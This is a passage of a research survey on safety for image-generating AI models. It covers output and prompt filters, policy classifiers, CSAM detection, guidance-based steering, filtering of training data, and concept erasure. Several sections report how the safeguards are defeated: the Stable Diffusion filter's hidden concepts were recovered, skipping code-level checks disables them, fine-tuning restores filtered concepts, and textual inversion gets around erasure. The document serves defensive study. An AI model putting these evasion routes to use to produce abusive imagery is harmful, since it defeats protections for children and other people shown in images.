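The output filter that CompVis supplied with Stable Diffusion in 2022 uses CLIP, which converts both text and pictures into vectors in a shared space. A picture of a dog and the word "dog" end up pointing in similar directions. The checker calculates the vector u of the finished picture and compares it with a stored vector v for each of 17 forbidden concepts, using cosine similarity:

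cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Every concept j has its own threshold, tⱼ, which CompVis set by hand. The checker blocks the picture if, for any concept,

cos(u, vⱼ) − tⱼ + a > 0

The adjustment a is normally zero. Three more stored vectors represent children, and if the picture's similarity to any of them exceeds that vector's threshold, a rises to 0.01, which makes the other 17 tests slightly stricter. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200. The result is 0.195 − 0.200 = −0.005, so the picture passes. If the checker also detects a child, the result becomes +0.005 and the software replaces the entire picture with a black one.

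CompVis published the vectors but not the words behind them, to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues recovered the words by computing CLIP vectors for many candidate words and looking for matches. All 17 concepts were sexual, so the checker did nothing about violence or gore. That gap came from the choice of list, and a developer could narrow it by adding more vectors and thresholds, without any training.

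A more basic weakness of the design is that a single vector has to summarize the whole picture, so it captures the general subject better than a small detail in one corner. The name of a concept is also only a rough stand-in for a policy. Later image filters mostly learn instead from pictures labeled acceptable or forbidden, and training finds the features that separate the two groups.

### Checking the prompt

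An input filter can stop a request before the operator uses any computing power to generate an image. The simplest version searches for forbidden words. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked something, but it blocks a request for a naked mole-rat and misses euphemisms. A trained text classifier does better because it takes the surrounding words into account.

Other filters work on the vectors that the generator's text encoder produces. This has an advantage over reading the raw text, because a string of characters that looks like nonsense to a person may still produce meaningful vectors. Qi and colleagues' GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the vectors back into ordinary language so that the filter can check the meaning they encode.

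Qi and colleagues built their own filter, SafeGuider, around the marker that the encoder adds to the end of every prompt. They found that this marker attends to all the other tokens and combines their meaning. The marker's vectors for ordinary prompts and for prompts written to evade safeguards form separate clusters. The gap was largest for prompts with injected symbols, which scored 0.993 on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of vectors lie. A three-layer neural network can therefore classify a prompt from the marker's vector alone.

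When SafeGuider classifies a prompt as unsafe, it edits the prompt instead of refusing it. It searches for changes to the prompt's tokens, keeping several promising versions at each step and scoring them for safety and for similarity to the original. The generator then makes an image from the best version. Qi and colleagues argue that this helps people who worded a request carelessly more than a refusal or a black square would. In their tests, SafeGuider removed 87 to 93 percent of sexually explicit content when the prompts resembled those in the filter's training data, and 82 to 89 percent when they came from other kinds of attack.

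### Classifiers that apply a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns its policy from the training labels, so allowing nudity in classical paintings, for example, means relabeling the examples and retraining the classifier. Several newer filters take the policy as written text along with the item to check, so the operator can change the rule by editing a sentence.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight language model, does this for text, so it suits prompts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that developers supply the policy when they run the model and can inspect the reasoning behind each decision. Similar systems for pictures use vision-language models, which accept an image and text together. LlavaGuard (2024) takes a policy with nine default categories that the operator can alter, and returns a rating, a category and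 a written explanation. Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025) has 4 billion parameters and covers sexual content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether a picture violates the policy, and the operator can set a threshold on the probability of "yes".

This is the best support for the claim that operators can retune a filter quickly. Rewriting the rule may take minutes, but testing the new wording still requires labeled images, and for some categories almost nobody can legally possess them.

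Flexibility can also reduce accuracy and speed. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* advises that a dedicated classifier may perform better on complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard needs too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. For its own services, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that its reasoning model should examine. The reasoning model sometimes runs in parallel with the service so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI intervenes if the model finds a problem.

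### The filters around ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the filters on a hosted service in unusual detail. First, a language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies and refuses violations before the image generator receives anything. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all the text and pictures that go into the generator. It considers uploaded pictures together with the prompt, because an innocent photograph and a short instruction can together produce an abusive edit. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

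OpenAI also filters the training data, so the service doesn't depend on these checks alone. Once a picture leaves the service, metadata and an invisible watermark can help others identify it as AI-generated.

OpenAI has kept the same basic checks across several generators. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, that system's safeguards shared their foundations with those of Images 1.5, and OpenAI built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on the same base. A developer who relied on erasure would have had to edit each new model.

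OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Each test ended with a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The table shows results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind Images 2.5, and compares its failures with those of Images 2.0.

| Category of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
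|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, including compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Sexual content stands out because blocking accounted for almost all of the protection. Only about one in ten of the hostile prompts for sexual content led to a harmless picture. For violence, most did, so the filters had relatively little to block. The "blocked" column combines refused prompts with finished pictures that OpenAI withheld, so the figures don't show which check was responsible.

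Sunburst's low failure rate for sexual content, 0.52 percent, may rest on a single picture. The reported percentages are what a test of 193 prompts would give, with one unsafe picture for Sunburst and four for Images 2.0. If the test was that size, a 95 percent confidence interval for Sunburst's failure rate extends up to about 2.9 percent. Someone who wants a 95 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe picture would need about 575 independent tries at the reported rate, but only about 100 at the top of the interval. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new systems in how often users would have seen an unsafe picture.

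OpenAI ran the test on its own system, with a fixed set of prompts and automated labels that may contain errors. The rates also don't measure how often ordinary users see forbidden pictures, since they rarely write such prompts. The system card gives no corresponding figure for harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much of this performance came from blocking too much.

### A classifier for child sexual abuse material

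Platforms have traditionally looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by hash matching. Software reduces each uploaded picture to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already verified as CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes using this technique on uploads, together with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Hash matching cannot recognize new pictures, and everything an image generator produces is new, so the operator needs a classifier to check the generator's output.

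Several such classifiers existed by 2026, including Thorn's and one that Google offers through its Content Safety API, but their developers had published little about how well they worked. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a new one with a model card, a document describing how developers built and tested a model. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, was a launch partner and has an interest in the classifier's success.

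The classifier's main signal estimates whether a picture is CSAM, and a second indicates whether such a picture may be AI-generated. The second signal matters because investigators need to know whether there may be a child to find and protect. OpenAI also has internal signals for especially severe subcategories.

Training a classifier like this is legally difficult because possessing the examples is a crime in most countries. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that receives reports of CSAM from technology companies. This let OpenAI train and test the classifier on material from past cases, under controlled access. The arrangement also makes the tests hard for outsiders to repeat, and OpenAI has called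 for shared, independent benchmarks.

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on labeled pictures it had set aside, and online, on pictures users had uploaded to its services. In the online evaluation, it estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision, the share of flagged pictures that are abusive, would rise from 10 to about 19 percent, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that it roughly doubled.

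This helps the people who review flagged pictures, because they see fewer family photographs from the bath or the beach. It also means that strangers examine fewer innocent users' pictures. But we can learn little from the comparison about how much abuse the classifier misses, because two tools that find the same number of abusive pictures may both miss many others.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. These figures cannot be ranked because fal's is the precision at one strict threshold, invideo AI's depends on its rules for banning people, and only SafetyKit's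 is a detection rate.

In the offline evaluation, the classifier's main signal detected 61.3 percent of abusive pictures whose subjects had been tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test set resembles reality, the abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI with making the problem visible and expect other classifiers to have similar biases, but nobody can check while the developers of those classifiers publish no results. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST.

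ROOST lists further limitations from the model card. The classifier performs worse on pictures of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Precision on a prepared test set can also differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where a far smaller share of pictures are abusive.

OpenAI offers the classifier free to organizations that can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. This condition reflects how operators expect to use a filter, alongside human reviewers and law enforcement. On the same day, OpenAI announced new warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abusive material. The company removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the person to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. An operator can't take any of these steps when someone runs a model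 privately.

### Steering the picture and rewriting the prompt

A filter that blocks a picture leaves the user without one. Inference-time steering and prompt rewriting aim to provide a safe picture instead and, like filters, don't change the model's weights.

The simplest steering technique is the negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. The sampler uses it in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

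ε̃ = ε(zₜ, n) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, n)]

Here n is the negative prompt, and guidance pushes the picture away from it. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the model predicts 0.20 with an empty prompt, 0.50 with the user's prompt and 0.60 with the negative prompt "nudity". Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 2.45, as in the ESD example. With the negative prompt, the result is 0.60 + 7.5 × (−0.10) = −0.15. Using a negative prompt adds no computation, but it affects every picture, including those that would not have shown the concept anyway.

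Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, is more selective. It keeps the empty prompt and makes a third prediction, for a text S that describes the unwanted content:

ε̃ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅) − μ · (ε(zₜ, S) − ε(zₜ, ∅))]

The sampler calculates μ separately for each number in the latent. Where the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the unsafe prediction by at least a set margin, μ is zero and guidance proceeds as usual. Elsewhere, μ is positive and depends on the gap between the two predictions. If μ is 0.5 in the example above, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.95, a milder correction than the negative prompt's. SLD can also skip the earliest steps, which helps preserve the picture's overall composition. It needs three predictions per step, while ordinary guidance needs two.

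Both techniques rely on the sampler making separate predictions with and without the prompt. Nguyen and Patel (2025) point out in *CGCE* that the techniques therefore fail on guidance-distilled versions of FLUX, which make only one prediction, and on generators such as Infinity that build a picture from tokens.

One alternative is to change the text vectors before generation starts. An earlier method, SAFREE, identifies the tokens in a prompt that are close to a forbidden concept and removes the part of their vectors that points toward it. With a single forbidden direction u of length 1, the new vector is

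v′ = v − (v · u) u

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (1, 0), then v′ is (0, 0.8). This correction works well with CLIP, in which different aspects of meaning tend to lie along separate directions. It works poorly with T5, the language model that FLUX also uses as a text encoder, because T5 spreads each word's meaning across the sentence. In a prompt about a naked woman, the vector for "woman" carries some of the meaning of "naked", so correcting only the suspicious token leaves the concept in place. When Nguyen and Patel corrected every token, the model added some clothing but did not fully remove the nudity. They also found that SAFREE's earlier success on Stable Diffusion 3 had depended heavily on negative prompts.

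Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure (CGCE) starts with a classifier that detects the concept in the prompt as a whole. A language model writes the training examples in pairs, such as "a photo of a nude girl" and "a photo of a girl", that differ only in the concept. Like ESD, this training has the advantage of requiring no images. The classifier compares each token of the prompt with words that describe the concept, using the same kind of attention as an image generator. The importance score sᵢ of each token i is its highest attention weight for any of those words. The classifier then combines the tokens, giving more weight to those with high scores, and outputs a probability f that the prompt contains the concept.

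If f is 0.5 or less, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise CGCE rewrites the prompt's vectors, e, in small steps:

g = s ⊙ ∇f(e)

e ← e − η · (‖e‖ / ‖g‖) · g

The gradient ∇f(e) shows how to change each vector to raise the probability, so subtracting it lowers the probability. Multiplying by the scores s concentrates the change on the tokens most related to the concept. The fraction ‖e‖ / ‖g‖ fixes the size of each step at a proportion η of the length of e. If that length is 50 and η is 0.01, every step moves the vectors by 0.5, however steep the gradient is. CGCE stops when the probability falls below the threshold or after a set number of steps.

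The classifier detected nearly all of more than 3,000 nudity prompts from published collections of attacks. It also flagged 7.2 percent of harmless captions from COCO with CLIP as the text encoder, and 11.3 percent with T5. Nguyen and Patel emphasize that CGCE preserves the original model's quality on safe prompts, but this is strictly true only for the roughly 90 percent of captions that the classifier doesn't flag. A false alarm does less harm than with an ordinary filter, since the user still gets a picture, though perhaps not quite the one requested. CGCE also checks only the prompt, so it can't detect forbidden content that comes from an uploaded photograph.

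An operator of a hosted service can add any of these methods to the filters described above. Once the weights are released, the methods have the same weakness as the Stable Diffusion safety checker, because each is code that runs around the generator. Whoever runs the model can skip SLD's third prediction, or send the text encoder's vectors to the image model without passing them through CGCE. Nguyen and Patel count leaving the weights unchanged as an advantage, but those weights can still produce everything they could before.

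## The case for filtering the training data

Concept erasure and output filters both start from a model that has already learned the unwanted concept. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it, which should leave nothing to erase and much less for a classifier to catch. Like erasure, it doesn't rely on separate safety code that users could switch off. A developer who trains only on filtered data also never creates an unerased original that someone could download.

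For these reasons, researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts the term in quotation marks because a retrained model may still produce what the developer removed.

Creţu and colleagues describe one of the first attempts, in which OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data for one version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. The developers then could not get that version to draw any person, even in a harmless picture. Removing a broad enough concept from the training data can therefore prevent users from generating it with prompts, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

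The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed much less. They used LAION-5B, a public collection of web images that came with a score for how likely each image was to be "not safe for work", and left out the images with high scores. Researchers including Gandikota and colleagues, who developed ESD, later showed that the model could still generate sexually explicit pictures.

### Why removing the illegal images is not enough

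An image generator can combine concepts that never appeared together in its training data. It can draw a giraffe in a spacesuit after learning about giraffes and spacesuits from separate pictures. This ability, called compositional generation, is much of why image generators are useful. It also means that a model trained on lawful pictures of children and lawful adult sexual content might combine the two into abuse imagery, even if its developer removed every illegal image from the data.

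In April 2024, the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human published child-safety principles that address this risk. Under the principles, developers should remove CSAM from their training data and address the danger of including depictions of children alongside adult sexual content (Thorn, 2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to the principles that month, and Invoke joined in July.

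The principles let each company decide how to do this. According to Thorn (2025), which did not verify the companies' reports, Metaphysic reported that it uses human moderators and AI tools to separate sexual content from depictions of children in its data. But Metaphysic gets its data from film studios, with the consent of the people shown, and lets only its own employees use its models. A developer that trains on billions of web images has a much harder task.

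Such a developer has to choose which of the two concepts to remove. Removing either would also remove CSAM, which contains both. Creţu and colleagues chose to test removing the concept of children, because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

Even a clearly defined concept can remain in pictures that nobody thought to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. The training data contained no unlicensed official pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can draw a recognizable Mickey. It learned the character from people's own photographs, including some from Disney World. Because Mickey was still in the data, the model did not have to combine two separate concepts to draw him.

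A broader filter would remove more of these indirect examples, but also more harmless material. A developer who removed every official image of Spider-Man would still have pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colors red and blue might work, but would take out far more than the developer intended.

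### How much unsafe output comes from unsafe data

Stable Diffusion 2 can't show how much filtering helped, because it also had a different text encoder from its predecessor. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by training the same model repeatedly on different versions of a dataset. The model is a rectified flow transformer, like FLUX, with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers used LlavaGuard to label almost 8 million training images in nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm, and it flagged 1.2 percent as unsafe. They removed all the flagged images from one version of the dataset and added duplicates of them to others.

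They tested each finished model with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were likely to produce unsafe pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that LlavaGuard judged unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures, harmful prompts | Unsafe pictures, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (original data) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

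Filtering made no measurable difference for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, removing the flagged images from the original data reduced unsafe pictures by about a fifth, from 22.8 to 18.3 percent. The larger reduction that Friedrich and colleagues emphasize, about 35 percent, is relative to a version of the data in which they had raised the share of flagged images to 5 percent. They found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering.

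The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The original dataset contained 96,000 flagged images. When the researchers put the same 96,000 into a dataset of only 1 million, unsafe output across all 10,000 prompts rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. When they kept the share at 1.2 percent in a dataset of the same size, the result did not differ significantly from the original. This is encouraging for developers with very large datasets, who will inevitably miss many unsafe images but may still keep the unsafe share low.

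Filtering nevertheless left most of the problem in place. Across all prompts, 16.6 percent of the filtered model's pictures were unsafe. LlavaGuard may have missed unsafe training images, so the researchers built a stricter dataset by excluding every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This lowered the figure only to 13.6 percent. Nearly all the training images in these tests were AI-generated, but using real web images instead raised the figure to 23.1 percent. Friedrich and colleagues suspect the model was composing unsafe pictures from safe parts.

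Changing the text encoder reduced unsafe pictures more than filtering did. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe meanings. With SafeCLIP and unfiltered training data, 13.0 percent of the model's pictures were unsafe, a lower share than for the filtered model with the default encoder. Combining SafeCLIP with filtered data lowered the share to 9.6 percent.

Filtering worked best for nudity and sexual content. Nudity made up 27.9 percent of the flagged training images and accounted for 1.8 points of the 4.1-point difference between the filtered and original models. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent but accounted for only 0.8 points. For hate and self-harm, the share of unsafe training images had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that a model has to be trained on images of naked bodies to generate them well, whereas a humiliating scene depends on how ordinary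 elements are combined.

They also ran their prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat. Developers may have been filtering out explicit images and paying less attention to other categories, although the comparison can't show what caused the trend. Friedrich works partly at Black Forest Labs, which contributed computing resources to the study and filters its own training data.

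### Testing a filter for pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues tested the child-safety recommendation more directly, in a study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They defined security as a game between a developer and an attacker. The attacker may first adapt the model, if their access allows it, and then chooses a prompt. The attacker wins if the picture has the properties they wanted, such as a particular age, style or person.

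The total time for a successful attack is roughly

t₁ + t₂ · Q

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed. The developer sets a minimum for the total, such as 20 years. If each picture takes 4 seconds and the attacker doesn't adapt the model, Q would have to be about 158 million. For an open-weight model, however, a high Q is not enough, because adapting the model may lower it. The researchers therefore say that adaptation should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

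To filter the training data, Creţu and colleagues first needed a program that could find pictures of children. They compared more than 20 methods, including face-based age estimation, vision-language models and keyword searches of captions. The best one combined a vision-language model with a long list of keywords. On hand-labeled pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, it detected 93.9 percent of the pictures that showed children but also flagged 35 percent of those that didn't.

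These errors add up in a large dataset. The filter removed 27.2 percent of CC3M, although only about 7 percent of the images showed a child, so roughly three-quarters of the images it removed did not show one. It still missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. On LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million web images with faces, the same filter detected only 87.3 percent of the pictures of children and missed about 519,000. Another method detected 92.4 percent, but it relied on commercial services and would have taken almost 33 years to check the images one at a time.

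The researchers then trained models on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets, using the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture with its denoising network trained from scratch. They used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse imagery, with children as the filtered concept and glasses as the one that remained in the data. The human raters who judged the pictures also estimated each child's age.

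The table gives the attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of success. It also shows how much older the children looked than those from the unfiltered model, after adjusting for differences in image style and quality.

| Attack on the filtered model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Extra years of age, CC3M | Extra years of age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written in advance | 12 | 9 | 7.89 | 7.26 |
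| Prompts improved automatically | 9 | 7 | 6.54 | 6.57 |
| Fine-tuning, then prompts written in advance | 1 more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | 2.61 | 3.25 |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of 22 to 24 percent per attempt, so the filter offered little protection even against someone who could only write prompts. It had a larger effect on apparent age. Children generated by the unfiltered models looked about seven and a half on average, and those generated by the filtered models looked about fifteen. Abuse imagery of a fifteen-year-old would still be unlawful, but Creţu and colleagues note that offenders have age preferences and that a less useful model might attract fewer of them.

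Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed nearly all the remaining protection. Filtering also failed to protect specific children. The researchers personalized their models on three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected. Raters found no significant difference in how well the filtered and unfiltered models reproduced each child's likeness. The developer's filter can't prevent this, because the user supplies the missing pictures.

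These results might reflect an imperfect filter. To find out what a perfect one would achieve, Creţu and colleagues used a cartoon character that first appeared in a game released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character from its name or from detailed descriptions. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. The result was almost the same when the researchers gave the character a meaningless name, so the model had not relied on a familiar word in the original name.

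This experiment shows that a model can learn a concept that was absent from its original training data and combine it with one it already has. It doesn't show that a realistic child would be as easy to add as a simple cartoon, especially to a model trained without any images of children.

Filtering out children also affected other pictures. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face data was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of that dataset's playground pictures contained children. CC3M has many pictures without people, and the model trained on its filtered data drew playgrounds as well as the unfiltered one. On both datasets, the filtered models drew older women when asked for a mother. More of the filtered LAION-Face model's pictures of women also looked like paintings or other artwork.

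A more precise filter corrected some of these changes but introduced others. With CC3M, for example, it made playgrounds harder to generate. A standard measure of overall image quality showed few significant differences, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss the damage.

### How far the result reaches

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for pictures of children give limited protection on hosted services and none once the weights are public. Supporters of filtering can reply that the experiment used small models and a proxy, glasses, that may behave differently from abuse imagery. Glasses change a small part of a face, while sexual content involves the whole body. Abuse imagery may therefore be harder for a model trained on filtered data to produce, but nobody can lawfully check. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and also tested filtering without the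 other safeguards a hosted service would normally have.

The experiment also removed only one of the two concepts. A developer could filter out explicit images as well, leaving the model with less to combine. Friedrich and colleagues' results for nudity suggest that this would help, but neither study tested the two filters together.

It is also unclear whether filtering would work better or worse in a commercial model. Creţu and colleagues expect it to work worse, because a filter that misses a fixed percentage of images leaves more of them in a larger dataset. They note that attackers needed fewer attempts with LAION-Face than with the much smaller CC3M. But the filter also left a larger share of child pictures in LAION-Face, about 2.1 percent of the remaining images compared with 0.6 percent in CC3M. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share mattered more than the number, so dataset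 size may explain little of the difference. They also tripled the size of their model and found almost no change in its unsafe output.

### What filtering does in language models

The best evidence that filtering can survive fine-tuning comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Filtering by keyword alone removed about 8 percent of the documents. A more selective version also used a classifier to review some of the documents flagged by keyword. The filtered models had much less of the unwanted knowledge and performed as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

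The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. In earlier work, safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, to keep the rest of each document. Filtering was more effective in larger models. Their largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It was also ten times more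 resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the medical knowledge than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Filtering has been less successful against toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained with some toxic text were more toxic at first, but after steering they produced less toxicity than models trained without it. The paper attributes this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes a model easier to steer away from it. Image generators could face a similar trade-off, since ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion both use the model's own prediction for an unwanted concept to decide what to avoid. If filtering made that prediction less accurate, these methods might work less well.

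O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small part of its training data, whereas toxicity is more of a propensity, which a model can display without any specialized facts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review later work in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find a similar pattern. Removing an entire scientific or engineering domain seems to give lasting protection, while removing simple propensities or narrow scientific topics does not. They also caution that results depend on how developers filter the data, and that developers often publish too little detail for a fair comparison.

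### Which case harmful imagery resembles

Nudity is like technical knowledge in that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, and Friedrich and colleagues found that removing those examples had a clear effect. Hate and humiliation seem closer to toxicity, because a model can depict them by arranging people and objects that appear in countless harmless pictures. Sexual images of children are harder to classify because they require visual knowledge, but a model can learn the parts separately from lawful images and may need few examples of each.

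Fine-tuning results also weaken the comparison with technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' language models did not recover dangerous knowledge through unrelated training. But when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered image generator on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It remained safer than the models trained on unsafe images and then fine-tuned in the same way. The increase may have come from a general improvement in the model's ability to produce realistic pictures rather than the return of any particular concept.

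How hard the missing data is to replace may matter more than whether we call it knowledge or a propensity. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker might struggle to collect enough good text about biological threats. They note that the harmless research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Photographs of people, however, are easy to find, and personalization needs only a few. The filtered language models could also answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt. This weakness is especially important for image generators, because an uploaded reference photograph can supply what filtering removed.

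The evidence so far therefore gives little reason to expect filtered image generators to resist fine-tuning as well as filtered language models do. But the experiments differ in what they removed. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole technical subject. Creţu and colleagues' filter left thousands of pictures of children in the data, and their test of perfect filtering used a single cartoon character. A closer comparison would require training a large image generator without any nudity, including in art and medical illustrations, and measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability to generate nudity.

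## Whether an erased concept is gone or only harder to reach

A model edited to forget churches may respond to the word "church" with a picture of an empty field. It may have lost the ability to draw churches, or only the connection between the word and the picture. Researchers call it removal if the model no longer holds the information, and suppression if the model still holds it but is less likely to show it. The difference matters most after a developer releases the weights, because users then have unlimited time to look for another way to produce a suppressed concept.

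### The argument that erasure is suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that editing a finished model cannot guarantee removal, because training spreads each photograph's influence across weights that also reflect millions of others. A developer can delete a photograph from a dataset, but nobody knows how to locate its influence in the weights and remove it. The sure way to remove that influence is to train a new model without the photograph. Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but the developer has to plan for them before the original training, so they don't work on an existing model.

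Concepts are also harder to define than individual photographs. Nudity or "Spiderman" is a pattern that a model learns from many examples, with no agreed boundary. Bogen and colleagues therefore class edits to a finished model as suppression, together with output filters. On this view, ESD and the Stable Diffusion safety checker both aim to make certain pictures less likely to reach the user, and neither can guarantee that the model will never produce them.

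Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does. For example, suppression cannot replace removal where a law requires removal. If a regulator ordered a developer to take someone's photographs out of a model, an edit that stopped the model from generating images of that person would leave the photographs' influence in the weights. Removal also doesn't guarantee suppression. CommonCanvas generated a recognizable Mickey Mouse without unlicensed official pictures in its training data.

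The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model, which tests the weights only indirectly. A prompt can also supply the information that the model is missing. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's data. A user enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people. An uploaded photograph can supply missing information to an image generator in the same way.

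Editing an image generator cannot stop people from misusing harmless outputs, such as by using an innocent portrait to impersonate its subject. Removing a concept and suppressing it also both tend to affect information that the developer meant to keep.

Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression is sometimes enough. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the information from its storage. Courts might likewise accept reasonable efforts to suppress a model's outputs, judged partly by how hard it is for testers to extract the hidden information. Bogen and colleagues suspect that most interested parties care mainly about outputs. They make an exception for illegal training data such as CSAM, where removal may be necessary, though not sufficient.

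This reply works best for hosted models. Google controls its own index and can correct a failure, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them, so it matters a great deal how well the suppression holds in released models. The argument also allows that an edit might remove a concept, even though nothing guarantees it. Researchers have tried to find out whether the concept is gone by attacking erased models.

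### Other routes through the text

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) looked for a substitute for the erased word. The substitute need not be a real word, because the image network receives the prompt as vectors, and these need not correspond to real words. Their attack uses textual inversion, a personalization technique. It takes example pictures of the concept and searches for a new vector that helps the erased model predict the noise added to them. If the search succeeds, a prompt containing this vector produces the concept even though the concept's name no longer does.

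The attacker needs the erased model's weights, knowledge of the erasure method, example pictures and a fair amount of computing power. Pham and colleagues assumed the attacker could not change the weights, because fine-tuning on enough examples would easily bring the concept back.

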